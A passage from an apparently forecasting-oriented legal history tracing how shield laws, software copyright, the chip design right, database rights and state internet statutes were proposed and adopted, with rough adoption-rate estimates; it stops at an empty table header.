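Early shield laws also listed the media they covered, so legislatures had to amend them as new media appeared. Kentucky's law covered only newspapers until 1952, when the legislature added radio and television. Pennsylvania added broadcasters in 1959 and magazines in 1968. Arkansas added radio in 1949 but television and Internet news only in 2011. Alabama never added magazines, and in 2005 a federal appeals court held that a magazine was not a newspaper under the state's statute. Each amendment extended an existing category, and some came decades after the medium appeared.

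### Forty-three states or forty-nine

Sources disagree widely about how many states have a shield law. The First Amendment Encyclopedia reports that 49 had "enacted some form of shield law" by 2018, but that figure wrongly includes states where only the courts protect reporters. Freedom Forum's *Reporter's Privilege* correctly describes the number as states with either a statute or a judicial ruling. An undated edition of the Congressional Research Service's *Journalists' Privilege to Withhold Information in Judicial and Other Proceedings* splits its 49 into 33 states with statutes and 16 with court decisions.

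According to the Reporters Committee's entries, 43 states now have a statute. Iowa, Massachusetts, Mississippi, Missouri and New Hampshire have only court-made protection. Utah's supreme court adopted a rule of evidence in 2008, because the state constitution gives the court, not the legislature, the main authority over such rules. Wyoming has neither a statute nor a ruling from its highest court.

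The count of 43 states includes New Mexico, though 42 is also defensible. New Mexico's supreme court ruled in 1976 that the legislature had no power to create a privilege for use in court, and the court later adopted its own rule. The statute still applies in legislative and executive proceedings, so it is counted here. The Idaho Capital Sun gave a lower count, calling Idaho the 41st state when its governor signed a shield law in March 2025. *Support for HB158* (2025), a letter from the Reporters Committee, had described Idaho as one of only ten states without one. The letter does not name the ten, but the difference may come from New Mexico and Hawaii. Hawaii's first law expired in 2013, and some lists may have missed the replacement that its governor signed in 2023.

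For a forecaster, the right number is 43 for how often legislatures accept a category and 49 for how often a reporter can expect some protection in a state court.

### *Branzburg* and Rule 501

*Branzburg* combined the cases of three reporters. Paul Branzburg had written about people making hashish in Kentucky, and Earl Caldwell and Paul Pappas had reported on the Black Panthers, a militant Black organization. Kentucky's courts held that the state's shield law protected only the identity of informants and did not excuse a reporter from describing crimes he had seen himself. The reporters argued that the First Amendment gave them a privilege, and lost five to four.

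The majority doubted that subpoenas would greatly reduce the flow of news. It also thought it would be hard to decide who qualified for the privilege, since freedom of the press belongs to the lone pamphleteer as much as to a large newspaper. But Justice Lewis Powell, who cast the fifth vote, wrote separately that judges could still weigh press freedom against the duty to testify when a subpoena served no legitimate need of law enforcement.

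Lower courts built on Powell's opinion. The Congressional Research Service's *The Reporter's Privilege and Government Employee Confidential Sources* (2026) finds that most federal appeals courts now recognize a qualified privilege, some only in civil suits. Unless the subpoena was issued in bad faith, none appears to recognize one before a grand jury, where the Supreme Court refused it in 1972.

In 1975 Congress gave judges a second way to recognize new privileges when it enacted the Federal Rules of Evidence. A committee of judges, lawyers and professors had drafted a list of nine specific privileges, including one for psychotherapists and their patients but none for reporters or for doctors in general. Congress could not agree on the list and replaced it with Rule 501, which leaves federal courts to develop privileges "in the light of reason and experience". During the debate a House sponsor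 said the rule would let courts develop a reporter's privilege case by case.

Federal judges have disagreed about whether Rule 501 of the Federal Rules of Evidence gives reporters a privilege. *New York Times* reporter Judith Miller refused to tell a grand jury who had revealed the identity of a CIA officer, and spent 85 days in jail in 2005. The three appeals judges in her case agreed that the First Amendment did not protect her, but they differed on Rule 501. One found no privilege for reporters before a grand jury, one declined to decide, and one found a qualified privilege but thought the prosecutor had overcome it.

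### The federal shield bills

Senator Arthur Capper of Kansas proposed a federal shield law in 1929, and Congress has still not passed one. Members introduced 86 bills in the first three years after *Branzburg*. All of them failed, partly because the news industry disagreed about what form the privilege should take, according to Freedom Forum. The effort largely subsided until the 2000s, when judges jailed several journalists. Vanessa Leggett, who was writing a book about a murder, spent 168 days in jail, and the videographer Josh Wolf spent 226.

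The House passed a shield bill in 2007 by 398 votes to 21 and another in 2009 by voice vote. A Senate committee approved a version in 2013, but it never reached a floor vote. In September 2022 the House passed the PRESS Act, which would stop federal agencies and courts from forcing journalists to identify sources except in narrow emergencies. Davis (2023), in *Federal Shield Law Could Go the Distance This Time*, noted that nobody had spoken or voted against it. Roll Call's *Lawmakers seek redo on federal freedom of the press protections* (2023) reported that Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas blocked it in the Senate.

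The PRESS Act failed the same way in the next Congress. The House passed it without objection in January 2024, under a procedure meant for uncontroversial bills (the Reporters Committee's *House passes PRESS Act* describes both House votes). After the November election, Donald Trump told Republicans to kill the bill. In December its sponsor, Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon, asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, and Cotton objected, according to VOA's *Bill to protect journalists fails in US Senate*.

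Besides Cotton's objection, the bill lacked floor time, which Senate leaders could have given it at any point in 2024. Four House majorities, three of them without a recorded vote against, have produced no law. Members risk little by letting a popular bill through when they expect the other chamber to stop it, so forecasters should give less weight to lopsided votes in one chamber, including the Arizona House's 53 to 4 vote for an AI privilege.

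Federal protection has shrunk since 2024. In April 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi withdrew Biden-era Justice Department rules that had barred prosecutors, in most cases, from forcing reporters to name their sources. The department then subpoenaed reporters at several newspapers over national security leaks, but withdrew the subpoenas in June and July 2026 after the newspapers challenged them, the Congressional Research Service reports. The Fulcrum's *Protecting the U.S. Press* found that members had not reintroduced the PRESS Act by mid-2025. In March 2026 Wyden and Representative Becca Balint of Vermont proposed a narrower measure to tighten the 1980 limits on searches of journalists' work (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, 2026). The Freedom of the Press Foundation's *New Congress must prioritize press freedom*, published three days after the November 2026 midterms, still called on Congress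 to pass the PRESS Act. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, but Trump could veto the bill.

### The objections

Cotton mainly objects that the bill would protect officials who leak secrets, along with the reporters who publish them. Supporters answer that the bill makes exceptions for terrorism and threats of imminent violence, and that no controversial leaks followed when the Justice Department restricted its own subpoenas in 2021. The second point is weak evidence, because the restrictions lasted less than four years and the public never hears of many leaks.

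Most federal disputes with reporters are about leaks, which leave little room for the sort of compromise that Texas reached. The 2013 bill tried to win over skeptics by excluding leaks of classified information if prosecutors could point to a significant harm to national security, but that would have given up much of the protection reporters wanted. The ordinary qualified privilege also gives reporters little protection in leak cases. As a dissenting judge pointed out in a 2006 case about the phone records of *New York Times* reporters, the reporter in a leak case is likely an eyewitness to the alleged crime, so prosecutors can nearly always show that they need the testimony and cannot get it elsewhere. State legislators rarely face this problem because leaks of national secrets are federal crimes.

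A reporter's privilege also requires a definition of who counts as a journalist. A narrow definition leaves out bloggers and book authors, while critics say a broad one would cover anybody with a social media account. Some journalists object that any definition lets the government license the press. The PRESS Act would cover anyone who regularly gathers or publishes news for the public, whether or not they earn a living from it.

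States differ widely on who can claim the reporter's privilege, which suggests that defining a reporter is awkward but possible. Florida covers only people who report news for gain or a livelihood, and excludes book authors. Delaware includes scholars and polemicists, but generally requires that they earn their living by preparing information for the public or have recently spent at least 20 hours a week on it. Hawaii lets people outside the profession claim the privilege if they prove their work closely resembles a journalist's.

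### Why therapists succeeded

In 1991 Mary Lu Redmond, a police officer in Illinois, shot and killed Ricky Allen. His family sued in federal court and demanded the notes from about fifty counseling sessions she had with a clinical social worker after the shooting. She and the social worker refused to hand them over. The trial judge told the jurors they could presume the notes were unfavorable to her, and they awarded the family $545,000.

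In *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), the Supreme Court ruled seven to two for Redmond and used Rule 501 to create a federal psychotherapist privilege. Justice John Paul Stevens's opinion relied heavily on the fact that all fifty states and the District of Columbia had enacted some form of the privilege. He reasoned that refusing to recognize it in federal court would break the promises that states had made to patients. He also noted that the drafters of the 1970s had put psychotherapists on their list, and argued that courts would lose little evidence because patients who feared disclosure would not make the damaging statements. Justice Antonin Scalia dissented, arguing that Congress should decide whether to create a federal privilege, since legislatures had created the privilege everywhere else.

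States began protecting the confidentiality of psychotherapy around 1950, and national recognition followed about 45 years later. Reporters still lack it 130 years after Maryland's law, though 49 states now offer them some protection. The judge who favored a privilege in Miller's case thought the reasoning in *Jaffee* applied to reporters too, so the difference needs explaining.

Timing partly explains why the Supreme Court recognized a privilege for therapists but not for reporters. When the Court heard the reporters' claim in *Branzburg*, 19 states had a statute protecting them, whereas all fifty had one for therapists by the time it heard their claim in 1996. *Branzburg* has since stood in the reporters' way because lower courts cannot overrule it. But even in 1996, only 29 states had a statute for reporters.

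Therapists also had an easier case to make than reporters. Courts can identify therapists by their state licenses, but reporters are not licensed. The federal government seldom needs a patient's notes to protect its own secrets, whereas it is the injured party whenever a reporter's source leaks them. The *Jaffee* majority accepted that patients would stay silent without a privilege, while the *Branzburg* majority was not convinced that sources would. The evidence was thin in both cases, so the Justices may have been influenced by how sympathetic they found each relationship.

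State consensus and a license do not seem to be enough for federal courts to recognize a privilege. New York enacted a doctor-patient privilege in 1828 and most states followed, yet federal courts have generally refused to recognize one. The committee that drafted the Federal Rules of Evidence proposed a privilege for therapists but not for doctors or reporters. An expert committee's endorsement may therefore matter as much as the number of states, as it seems to have done for strict product liability, although the refusals for doctors and reporters and the one success for therapists cannot prove it.

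The Supreme Court has rarely used Rule 501 to create privileges. It created one in *Jaffee* but has refused at least two other requests, from a state legislator in 1980 and from a university that wanted to protect its tenure reviews in 1990. One success in three requests gives an estimated success rate of 40 percent by the small-sample formula, (1 + 1) / (3 + 2). This is an upper bound for a new claim, because the count omits every request that lower courts rejected and the Justices never heard. Those include requests from reporters. The Court declined to hear Miller's appeal in 2005 and that of James Risen, another *New York Times* reporter, in 2014, when prosecutors wanted him to identify a CIA source.

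## Software, chip designs and databases, 1964 to 2005

American companies that wanted rights in software, chip designs or databases could not begin by winning over one sympathetic state, because patents and copyright are federal. They all complained that their products were expensive to make and cheap to copy, and that neither patents nor copyright clearly covered them. An inventor can patent only something new that would not be obvious to a specialist, and most programs and chip layouts would fail that test. Copyright is easier to get and lasts much longer, but it protects an author's expression, not facts, methods or most useful articles.

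Software received copyright protection, and chip designs received a right of their own. Congress never passed a database right, but the European Union adopted one in 1996.

### Registering programs under the rule of doubt

North American Aviation made the first known attempt to copyright a program in 1961, when it applied to register one stored on magnetic tape, according to Mostly IP History's *Fifty-Five Years of Software Copyright* (2019). General Dynamics registered a physics program in February 1963, while the U.S. Copyright Office was still considering North American's application. In April 1964 John Banzhaf, a law student at Columbia, submitted two short programs, one of which a student newspaper had printed. Newspaper contributions were ordinarily copyrightable, and Banzhaf's prompted the Office to settle its policy, announcing on May 19, 1964, that it would register programs.

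The Copyright Office acknowledged that it was unsure whether a program was the "writing of an author", which is what the Constitution lets Congress protect. It was also unsure whether a tape that only a machine could read was a copy, because the Supreme Court had held in 1908 that a piano roll was not a copy of the music on it. The Office registered programs anyway under its rule of doubt, which gave applicants the benefit of the doubt and left the final answer to judges, so registration did not establish that copyright protected programs.

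Few companies registered copyright in their programs. Programmers were writing roughly a million programs a year, but the US Copyright Office had registered only 1,205 by the start of 1977. IBM and Burroughs, both makers of large computers, accounted for 971 of them. Pamela Samuelson, in *A Case Study on Computer Programs*, suggests that the requirement to deposit the full source code, the version that programmers write and read, put companies off because it would have exposed their trade secrets. But she thinks the main reason was that software did not yet have a mass market.

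In 1970 Stephen Breyer, then a Harvard law professor and later a Supreme Court justice, argued that the software industry did not need copyright. Samuelson (2012), in *The Uneasy Case for Software Copyrights Revisited*, retraces his reasoning. Computer makers included basic software in the price of the machine, and customers commissioned most other programs. Someone who copied a packaged program could not supply the installation and maintenance that buyers also wanted. Independent software firms had raised their sales from $12 million to $320 million in six years while hardly using copyright. Breyer also feared that a broad copyright would push programmers to write in odd ways to avoid looking like copyists. Samuelson thinks his doubts were right for 1970, but that the case for copyright grew stronger once companies sold programs off the shelf to millions of people.

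### CONTU and its dissenter

Congress was rewriting the whole copyright law in these years and did not want computers to delay it. At a meeting on the draft in August 1964, the lawyer Morton David Goldberg asked whether programs were copyrighted works. The head of the Copyright Office replied that he knew of no harder or more important problem, according to CONTU's *Summary of the Legislative History of Computer-Related Issues and the Photocopy Issue*. In July 1967 about 150 representatives of authors, publishers, librarians, educators and computer users met with Senate staff and unanimously backed a separate study commission, which Congress created seven years later.

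The National Commission on New Technological Uses of Copyrighted Works (CONTU) heard more than 100 witnesses between October 1975 and July 1978, according to its former director in *Testimony of Arthur J. Levine Before the House of Representatives*. Meanwhile, Congress passed the Copyright Act of 1976, which included a section that left the law on computer uses unchanged until the commission reported.

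The majority in CONTU's *Computers and Copyright* reasoned that if anyone can copy a program cheaply, its creator will release it only in four situations: the first sale covers the whole cost, the law stops copying so that many buyers can share the cost, a government or foundation pays, or the creator does not care about money. Relying on the first sale would make programs too expensive for most buyers, and the last two situations were rare outside universities and government projects. The commission therefore concluded that programs needed legal protection. Copyright had already expanded to cover films and sound recordings, and the commission proposed stating explicitly that it covered programs too.

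The novelist John Hersey, a member of the commission, dissented. In *Dissent of Commissioner Hersey*, he accepts that the text a programmer writes deserves copyright but argues that the finished program is a machine part. He compares it to a cam, a shaped piece of metal that makes a drill advance, pause and retract. One could write out the cam's movements as instructions, but nobody would call the cam a literary work.

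Hersey also attacked the evidence. The commission had received no example of software theft that other laws could not deal with, and a study it had paid for concluded that copyright was "of monumental insignificance to the industry". The trade associations that pressed hardest for copyright, the Computer and Business Equipment Manufacturers' Association and the Information Industry Association, mainly represented big corporations. The main association of independent software firms sent only a written statement of support. Hersey suspected that the large companies wanted to tie their software to their own hardware.

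His points about need were strong in 1978, but personal computers soon created a mass market in which cheap copying did threaten sales. He was right that companies would claim copyright and trade secrecy together. Samuelson reports that the Copyright Office later cut the deposit to the first and last 25 pages of source code and let owners black out secrets.

Congress enacted the commission's main proposals in December 1980, a little over two years after the report. The amendment defined a computer program as a set of instructions that a computer uses, directly or indirectly, to bring about a result. A court soon had to apply that definition to the finished machine part that Hersey had described. Franklin Computer had copied Apple's operating system so that its own machine could run programs written for the Apple II. Franklin argued that an operating system is a method of running a computer,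 and that code stored in a chip is not a literary work. In 1982 a trial judge in Philadelphia found these arguments strong enough to refuse Apple an injunction. In *Apple v. Franklin* (1983) a federal appeals court reversed that decision and held that copyright covers operating systems, machine-readable code and programs stored in chips.

### The special software right

Some lawyers had proposed a separate, *sui generis* right for software since at least 1970. The best-known version came from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, which published model provisions in 1978 for countries to copy into their own law. Samuelson points out that CONTU did not consider such a right. It compared copyright only with existing laws, and it cited the model provisions as support for copyright, arguing that they gave almost the same protection as American copyright.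 That similarity may have made legislatures less likely to adopt the provisions, since they gained little by passing a new statute with nearly the same effect as the old one.

Japan came closer to adopting a special right for software than any other major software producer. Its trade ministry proposed 15 years of protection with compulsory licenses, which would in some circumstances force owners to let others use their programs for a fee. American companies saw the licenses as a way for Japanese firms to take their products. Partly because of American pressure, the government chose a rival proposal from the ministry in charge of copyright. Parliament put software under copyright in 1985, following the American example, as Durney recounts. The United States also pressed Brazil to repeal a special software law that favored Brazilian developers.

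Some European Community officials wanted a new law for software, but those who favored copyright won. In December 1988 the Commission published a draft directive, which member states would have to write into their own statutes once it was adopted. By then companies disagreed only about the details. IBM opposed any right to decompile programs, which means turning machine code back into something a programmer can read. Sun Microsystems wanted rivals to have that right. The final directive of 1991 put programs under copyright as literary works and allowed decompilation where a developer needed it to make another program work with the decompiled one.

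In April 1994 the TRIPS agreement, the intellectual property part of the world trade treaties, required its members to protect programs as literary works. From then on a member could add a special right on top of copyright but could not replace copyright without breaking the treaty.

Samuelson, the computer scientist Randall Davis, the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor and the law professor Jerome Reichman made the fullest case for a special right in *A Manifesto Concerning the Legal Protection of Computer Programs* (1994). They argued that a program is a machine built out of text, and that customers pay for what it does. Copyright cannot stop a rival from writing new text that behaves the same way unless judges stretch it to cover how the program functions, and then it protects too much. Reichman had seen courts swing between too little and too much protection in industrial design, which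 also mixes art and function, and expected the same with software. A special right could cover a program's valuable functional parts for a short time and leave the code to copyright. In an article for a technical audience, Davis, Samuelson and colleagues called the needed changes small but warned that the existing system could not work in the long term.

In *Four Reasons and a Paradox* (1994), Jane Ginsburg defended copyright for software and doubted that any legislature would enact the proposed software-specific scheme or that countries would agree on it. She has been right so far. Copyright has lasted, contrary to the forecast that it could not, although courts spent years working out how much of a program it covers beyond the code.

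Copyright had several advantages over a new right for software. Companies had been registering programs since 1964, so Congress only had to confirm an existing practice. Copyright treaties already obliged most trading partners to protect one another's authors, whereas a new right would have needed a new treaty. Nearly every software company wanted at least a remedy against exact copies, which copyright supplied. Professors and a few officials supported a special right for software, but no industry campaigned for it in Washington. Chip makers did campaign for protection, and they received a special right although they had asked for copyright.

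### Chip designs

Manufacturers build a chip in layers, using stencils called masks to control where each material goes. The legal term for the complete set of patterns is "mask work." Anyone who buys a chip can strip it down, photograph each layer and trace the design. By 1983 a new design could cost $40 million to $50 million, while a copy took three to six months and cost $50,000 to $100,000, according to Kasch's *The Semiconductor Chip Protection Act*. American companies blamed copying for the sales they were losing to Japanese competitors.

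Copyright covers the design of a useful article only as far as its artistic features can be separated from its function, and a chip layout has no artistic features to separate. The Copyright Office did register layout drawings, but it warned applicants that registration did not cover the chip itself. In 1977 Intel submitted actual chips, and the Office refused them. Intel sued, then dropped the case when a member of Congress introduced a bill in 1978 to add mask works (chip layouts) to the works protected by copyright. The bill was the first formal proposal to protect chip layouts, and it lapsed when the session ended.

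At an April 1979 hearing in San Jose on the successor bill, members of Congress were surprised to find the industry split. Some companies feared that the bill would outlaw reverse engineering, the common practice of taking a rival's chip apart to learn how to make a compatible one. One company testifying for the bill accused an opponent of pirating its designs. Congress did nothing more on the subject for three and a half years.

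In 1983 Intel tried again with the support of the 57 members of the Semiconductor Industry Association, and the companies now agreed that the law should permit reverse engineering. Outside the industry, publishers, computer manufacturers and the Copyright Office doubted that copyright should cover chips. One problem was that fair use, the copyright rule that allows some copying for purposes such as research, would have had to expand greatly to let a company build a competing product from what it had copied. L. Ray Patterson, a law professor at Emory University, persuaded Congress that protecting purely useful objects would erode copyright's purpose. In April 1984 the House replaced its copyright bill with one that created a separate right. The House Judiciary Committee's *Semiconductor Chip Protection Act of 1984* (1984) records a voice vote with no objection. The Senate conceded on the form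 of the right, both chambers passed the bill unanimously, and the president signed it in November.

The publishers and the computer industry did not oppose the chip makers' goal. They only wanted to keep chips out of copyright law, so Congress could satisfy everyone by creating a new legal category.

Under the act, the owner of an original mask work can stop others from reproducing it and from importing or selling chips that contain it. Protection lasts ten years, and the owner must register the design within two years of first selling the chip. A competitor may copy a layout to study it and use what it learns in its own original design. If the competitor can show records of real study and investment, its chip infringes only if it is nearly identical to the original; without such records, ordinary similarity is enough.

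### How the chip right spread abroad

Because the right was new, no treaty protected American chips in other countries, so Congress offered foreigners protection on conditions. According to the text in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Protection of Semiconductor Chip Products*, a foreign owner qualified by selling the chip first in the United States or by being from a country that had a chip treaty with the United States. The president could also extend protection to countries that treated American designs equally well. A late amendment, section 914, let the Commerce Department temporarily protect chips from countries that were making good-faith progress toward a similar law.

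Other countries moved quickly. Japan passed a chip law in 1985, and the European Community adopted a directive in December 1986. *Semiconductor Chip Protection as a Case Study* (Goldberg, 1993) reports that nineteen countries, including Japan, Germany, Canada and the United Kingdom, had received temporary U.S. protection. The U.S. government had never used the permanent route to protection, so foreign companies' rights depended on temporary orders that Congress kept extending. Goldberg, the lawyer who had asked about software in 1964, called this arm-twisting and thought it might explain why other countries resisted a treaty. At the U.S. Senate hearing *Issues Confronting the Semiconductor Industry* (1987), a senator who had helped develop the act said its drafters had meant it to become the worldwide standard.

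A WIPO treaty on chip designs, opened for signature in Washington in 1989, failed. It offered only eight years of protection and let governments grant broad compulsory licenses, and no major chip-producing country supported it. A year later only eight countries had signed, including India, Egypt and China. In 1994 negotiators wrote the substance of the treaty into TRIPS, with a ten-year term and other changes that the United States and Japan wanted. TRIPS gave software the same worldwide coverage, though software had needed no special treaty first.

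### A law with few cases

Companies have rarely used the chip act in court. In the first eight years, judges published a decision in only one dispute, in which Brooktree won $26 million from Advanced Micro Devices. *A Bridge Between Copyright and Patent Law* (Hsieh, 2018) found one more significant case, the 2005 appeals court decision in *Altera v. Clear Logic*, and none later. Owners registered a little over 1,000 mask works between 2008 and 2012, according to a study quoted in JD Supra's *The War That Never Happened*.

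Kasch doubts that the lack of lawsuits shows the law deterred copying, and points instead to technology. By the early 1990s chips had become so intricate that a traced copy usually would not work, and a copier had to redo much of the engineering. He also reexamines the evidence of piracy from 1979. One main exhibit was a Toshiba memory chip that Intel's supporters described as a copy of Intel's. Toshiba's chip was smaller, appeared to use a more advanced manufacturing process and came out a year and a half later, which suggests legitimate reverse engineering. Soviet engineers did appear to have traced another Intel chip line by line, but an American statute could do little about that.

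Goldberg blames the reverse-engineering exception, which he thinks nearly eliminates the protection. By 1993 specialist firms would take a chip apart for $10,000 to $30,000 and supply the paperwork a defendant needed. He also criticizes the narrow definition of a chip, which leaves out flat-panel displays and other products made with the same kind of masks. Congress tailored the right to the technology of the late 1970s and would have had to amend the act each time manufacturing changed. Software copyright needed few amendments because its terms were general.

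### Databases: *Feist* and the European right

Until 1991, some American courts gave copyright to anyone who had worked hard to compile facts. In *Feist Publications v. Rural Telephone Service*, a Kansas telephone company sued a publisher that had copied listings from its white pages. The Supreme Court ruled that facts cannot be copyrighted and that a compiler gets copyright only for some creativity in selecting or arranging them. It found no such creativity in an alphabetical list of every subscriber. As Samuelson notes, the Court based this rule on the Constitution, so Congress could not restore the old one by amending the copyright law.

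European countries disagreed about what made a database original enough for copyright. In 1992 the European Commission proposed a directive to settle the copyright question and add a limited new ten-year right against unfair copying of a database's contents. The Nordic countries had already given catalogs ten-year protection since the early 1960s. The final directive of 1996 went further. It covers any database whose maker has invested substantially in obtaining, checking or presenting its contents, and lets the maker stop others from taking or reusing a substantial part. The right lasts 15 years, and a substantial new investment starts a new term. Agence Europe's *Evaluation of EU rules on databases* (2005) lists telephone directories, music charts and football fixtures among the things the right could protect.

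The directive also borrowed reciprocity from the American chip act. Companies from outside the EU could claim the right only if their own country offered comparable protection, so American publishers could argue to Congress that without a database law their products would lack this protection in Europe. Large publishers could also qualify through a European subsidiary, which weakened the argument.

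### The American bills

The first American bill, introduced in May 1996, would have protected databases for 25 years. It failed without a hearing, and a draft WIPO database treaty failed that December. Representative Howard Coble of North Carolina then sponsored H.R. 2652, which was based on Congress's power over commerce rather than on copyright. Route Fifty's *Congress weighs bill to protect data ownership* (1998) described it as a new form of intellectual property and noted that state and local governments could not use it to control their records.

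The House passed the bill by voice vote in May 1998 and passed it again in August as part of a larger copyright bill. Senate negotiators took it out in October, after the Justice Department raised constitutional objections. No later database bill got as far. Like the federal shield bills, the 1998 bill passed the House without recorded opposition and stalled in the Senate.

Large publishers such as Reed Elsevier and Thomson supported the bills, as did the National Association of Realtors, whose members depend on property listings. The opponents included libraries, universities, scientific societies, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, and companies such as AT&T, Bloomberg and Yahoo that built products from other people's data. Librarians argued in C&RL News that American law had protected creativity and left facts free for more than 200 years, and asked readers to lobby the House against Coble's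 next bill, H.R. 354.

From 1999 the opponents also had their own bills. The House Commerce Committee backed a narrower alternative to Coble's bill, and neither reached a floor vote. Bernadette Murphy of the American Library Association reported the same contest in 2004. The Judiciary Committee had approved H.R. 3261, which would have let database owners sue people who took a substantial part of their data. The Commerce Committee sent that bill back with an unfavorable recommendation and approved H.R. 3872, which defined the offense narrowly and would have left enforcement to the Federal Trade Commission. Libraries welcomed H.R. 3872, but neither bill passed and the campaign ended.

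Companies that sold data and companies that reused it had different interests, and no clause like the chip makers' exception for reverse engineering satisfied both. Publishers were also asking for a special right when American databases were already selling well without one.

### What the European right achieved

In November 2004 the European Court of Justice narrowed the European database right in a case about horse races. The British Horseracing Board had sued the bookmaker William Hill for using its lists of runners. The court held that only investment in collecting existing data counts, not investment in creating it, so the board lost. Football leagues lost similar cases the same day, and the rulings made it hard to protect data that a company's own machines produce.

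The European Commission published its first evaluation in December 2005 and found the database right's effect on database production "unproven". It relied partly on a directory of the world's databases, which had 3,095 entries from EU countries in 2004, against 3,092 in 1998, when the first members were putting the right into national law. Western Europe's share of entries fell from 33 to 24 percent between 2002 and 2004, while North America's rose from 62 to 69 percent, although the United States had no such right. The number of entries does not reflect the size or value of each database, and the collapse of Internet companies after 2000 affected the figures. The figures don't prove that the right did harm, but an effective incentive should have had some visible effect on them.

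The Commission's other source was an online survey of the industry. Most respondents said the right had brought legal certainty, lowered the cost of protecting databases and created business opportunities, and publishers called it crucial to their success, according to Law Wire (2006). These companies held the right, so their answers show how hard they would fight to keep it but are little evidence of whether it increased production. The Free Software Foundation Europe's *EU Database Directive* mocked the result as faith-based legislation.

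The evaluation set out four options: repeal the whole directive, withdraw the new right, amend it or leave it alone. The European Commission left it alone. It evaluated the right again in 2018, according to its page on database protection, and the right is still in force. Once lawmakers have created a category, people who hold rights under it have a reason to defend it, and critics have to find the votes for repeal. The American chip act has survived in the same way, though hardly anyone uses it.

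### How long each proposal took

| Proposal | First formal proposal | First recognition | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright in software, United States | 1964, Copyright Office announcement | 1980, act of Congress | 16 |
| Special right in software | 1978, WIPO model provisions | none in a major software-producing country | none after 48 |
| Special right in chip designs, United States | 1978, House bill | 1984, act of Congress | 6 |
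| Special right in databases, European Union | 1992, Commission proposal | 1996, directive | 4 |
| Special right in databases, United States | 1996, House bill | none | none after 30 |

The software figure depends most on the starting date. It would be 19 years from North American Aviation's application but only two from CONTU's report. It would be eight years if any country's law counted, because the Philippines listed computer programs in a copyright decree in 1972. The new categories that succeeded took four and six years, less than extending copyright to software, even though an extension requires less of lawmakers. Software protection had to wait for a market to develop, whereas chip makers and database publishers already had products to protect when they first asked.

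Supporters pursued the failed software proposal for about 16 years, from the model provisions to the *Manifesto*, and the failed American database proposal for eight. The three successes took 26 years in total, so the five proposals produced three adoptions in 50 years of waiting, a hazard of 6 percent a year. At that rate, a similar proposal would have a 46 percent chance of adoption within ten years. The estimate is probably too high for a typical proposal, because an organized industry backed four of these five and most new legal ideas start without that support.

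## Internet records and data: search privilege, data ownership and the rules passed instead, 1978 to 2026

Congress and the courts dealt with software, chips and databases one at a time. By the mid-1990s lawyers were arguing about the broader question of whether the Internet needed its own body of law.

Frank Easterbrook, a federal appeals judge, spoke at a conference on cyberspace law and compared the subject to "the law of the horse". Judges hear many cases about people who sell horses, race them or get kicked by them. He argued that a course on those cases would teach little, because the principles that decide them come from the general law of contracts, property and torts.

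Easterbrook's (1996) stronger argument, in *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse*, was that lawyers' beliefs about computers were probably false and their predictions worthless, so a statute written to fit the technology would fit it badly within a few years. His example was the photocopier. Courts had reached opposite answers on whether researchers could copy journal articles, and the Supreme Court had split four to four on the question. He saw little hope of matching the law to fast-changing computers if judges were still struggling with a machine that everyone understood.

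Easterbrook supported some new categories. He wanted lawmakers to create property rights because people cannot trade what nobody clearly owns. His example was Internet domain names, which companies then gave to whoever asked first. A satirist had claimed an address that looked like the home of President Clinton's reelection campaign. Congress and the courts took up the idea quickly. In 1999 Congress let trademark owners sue people who registered their trademarks as domain names in bad faith, and in 2003 a federal appeals court held that a domain name is property under California law.

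Lawrence Lessig, a law professor who had heard the talk, replied three years later in *The Law of the Horse* (1999), which described four things that constrain behavior: law, social norms, prices and architecture, meaning the way people have built a place or a machine. On the Internet, the architecture is code. A ban on selling pornography to children works in a shop because the clerk can see that the customer is a child. An online seller could not see this, and in 1997 the Supreme Court struck down Congress's first attempt to apply such a ban online because it burdened adults too heavily. So lawmakers who apply an old rule unchanged to the Internet may get a different result, and they have to decide whether to accept it or require someone to change the code.

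Lessig himself suggested a statute requiring web browsers to offer a children's mode, which would tell each site that the user was a minor without revealing anything else. California enacted a similar law in 2025, which will require operating systems to tell apps the user's age group starting in 2027. The law came 26 years after Lessig's proposal, even though the proposal was neither expensive nor technically hard.

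Atkinson and Morrison (2024), in *Unsettled Law*, observe that both men were partly right. Courts kept applying ordinary tort, contract and copyright law to the Internet, and Congress added special statutes on digital copying, hacking, children's data and electronic communications. The statutes on hacking and electronic communications date from 1986, ten years before Easterbrook gave the advice they depart from.

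In January 2026 the law professor Gregory Dickinson, in *Law Proofing the Future*, restated the case for leaving general law alone. He argues that people greet a new technology with wonder and then with fear, and that the fear produces statutes. In his view, legislators cannot gather the scattered knowledge they would need to write good ones, and the largest companies have the most to gain from shaping the rules and can best afford to obey them. After Mississippi required social media companies to verify users' ages, the small network Bluesky stopped operating in the state. Dickinson accepts some new law but wants it to be "rare, modest, and general".

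American states have passed many new computer laws since 1978. But the ones that spread fastest were mostly modest and general, and the most elaborate law failed.

### Laws that nearly every state passed

In 1977 Virginia's supreme court threw out the larceny conviction of a graduate student who had used a university's computer without permission. Larceny required carrying off a thing, and the court held that computer time was not a thing that could be carried off. The decision illustrates the gap that Easterbrook's critics had in mind.

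Florida passed the first state computer crime statute in 1978, after insiders at a Miami dog track used its computer to print fake winning tickets. Arizona followed the same year. About half the states had such a law by 1984, when Congress passed the first federal one. Vermont, the last state without one, passed its law in 1999.

Legislatures next took up electronic contracts. Many statutes required a signature or a written document, and it was unclear whether an email or a click qualified. In 1995 Utah passed a law built around one method of encrypted signature, but few people used the method, and the legislature repealed the law in 2006. The Uniform Law Commission's Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999 instead covers any technology. Under the act, nobody may refuse to enforce a contract or signature solely because it is electronic. California adopted it within months. In 2000 Congress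 passed a similar federal rule and let states replace it with their own by adopting the uniform act, which gave legislators a reason to hurry. Illinois became the 49th state to adopt the act in 2021, and New York has its own statute.

Breach notification laws require an organization to tell people when someone has obtained their personal information without permission. California enacted the first in September 2002, after an intruder got into a payroll database covering some 265,000 state employees. No other state copied it for two years. In February 2005 the data broker ChoicePoint admitted that it had sold records on about 145,000 people to criminals posing as businesses. It first notified only Californians, because only California required it to. Officials in other states were furious, and more than twenty states passed notification laws before the end of the year. Alabama was the last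 state to pass one, in March 2018.

| Law | First state | Half the states | Last state so far | Years from first to last | Average hazard until half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
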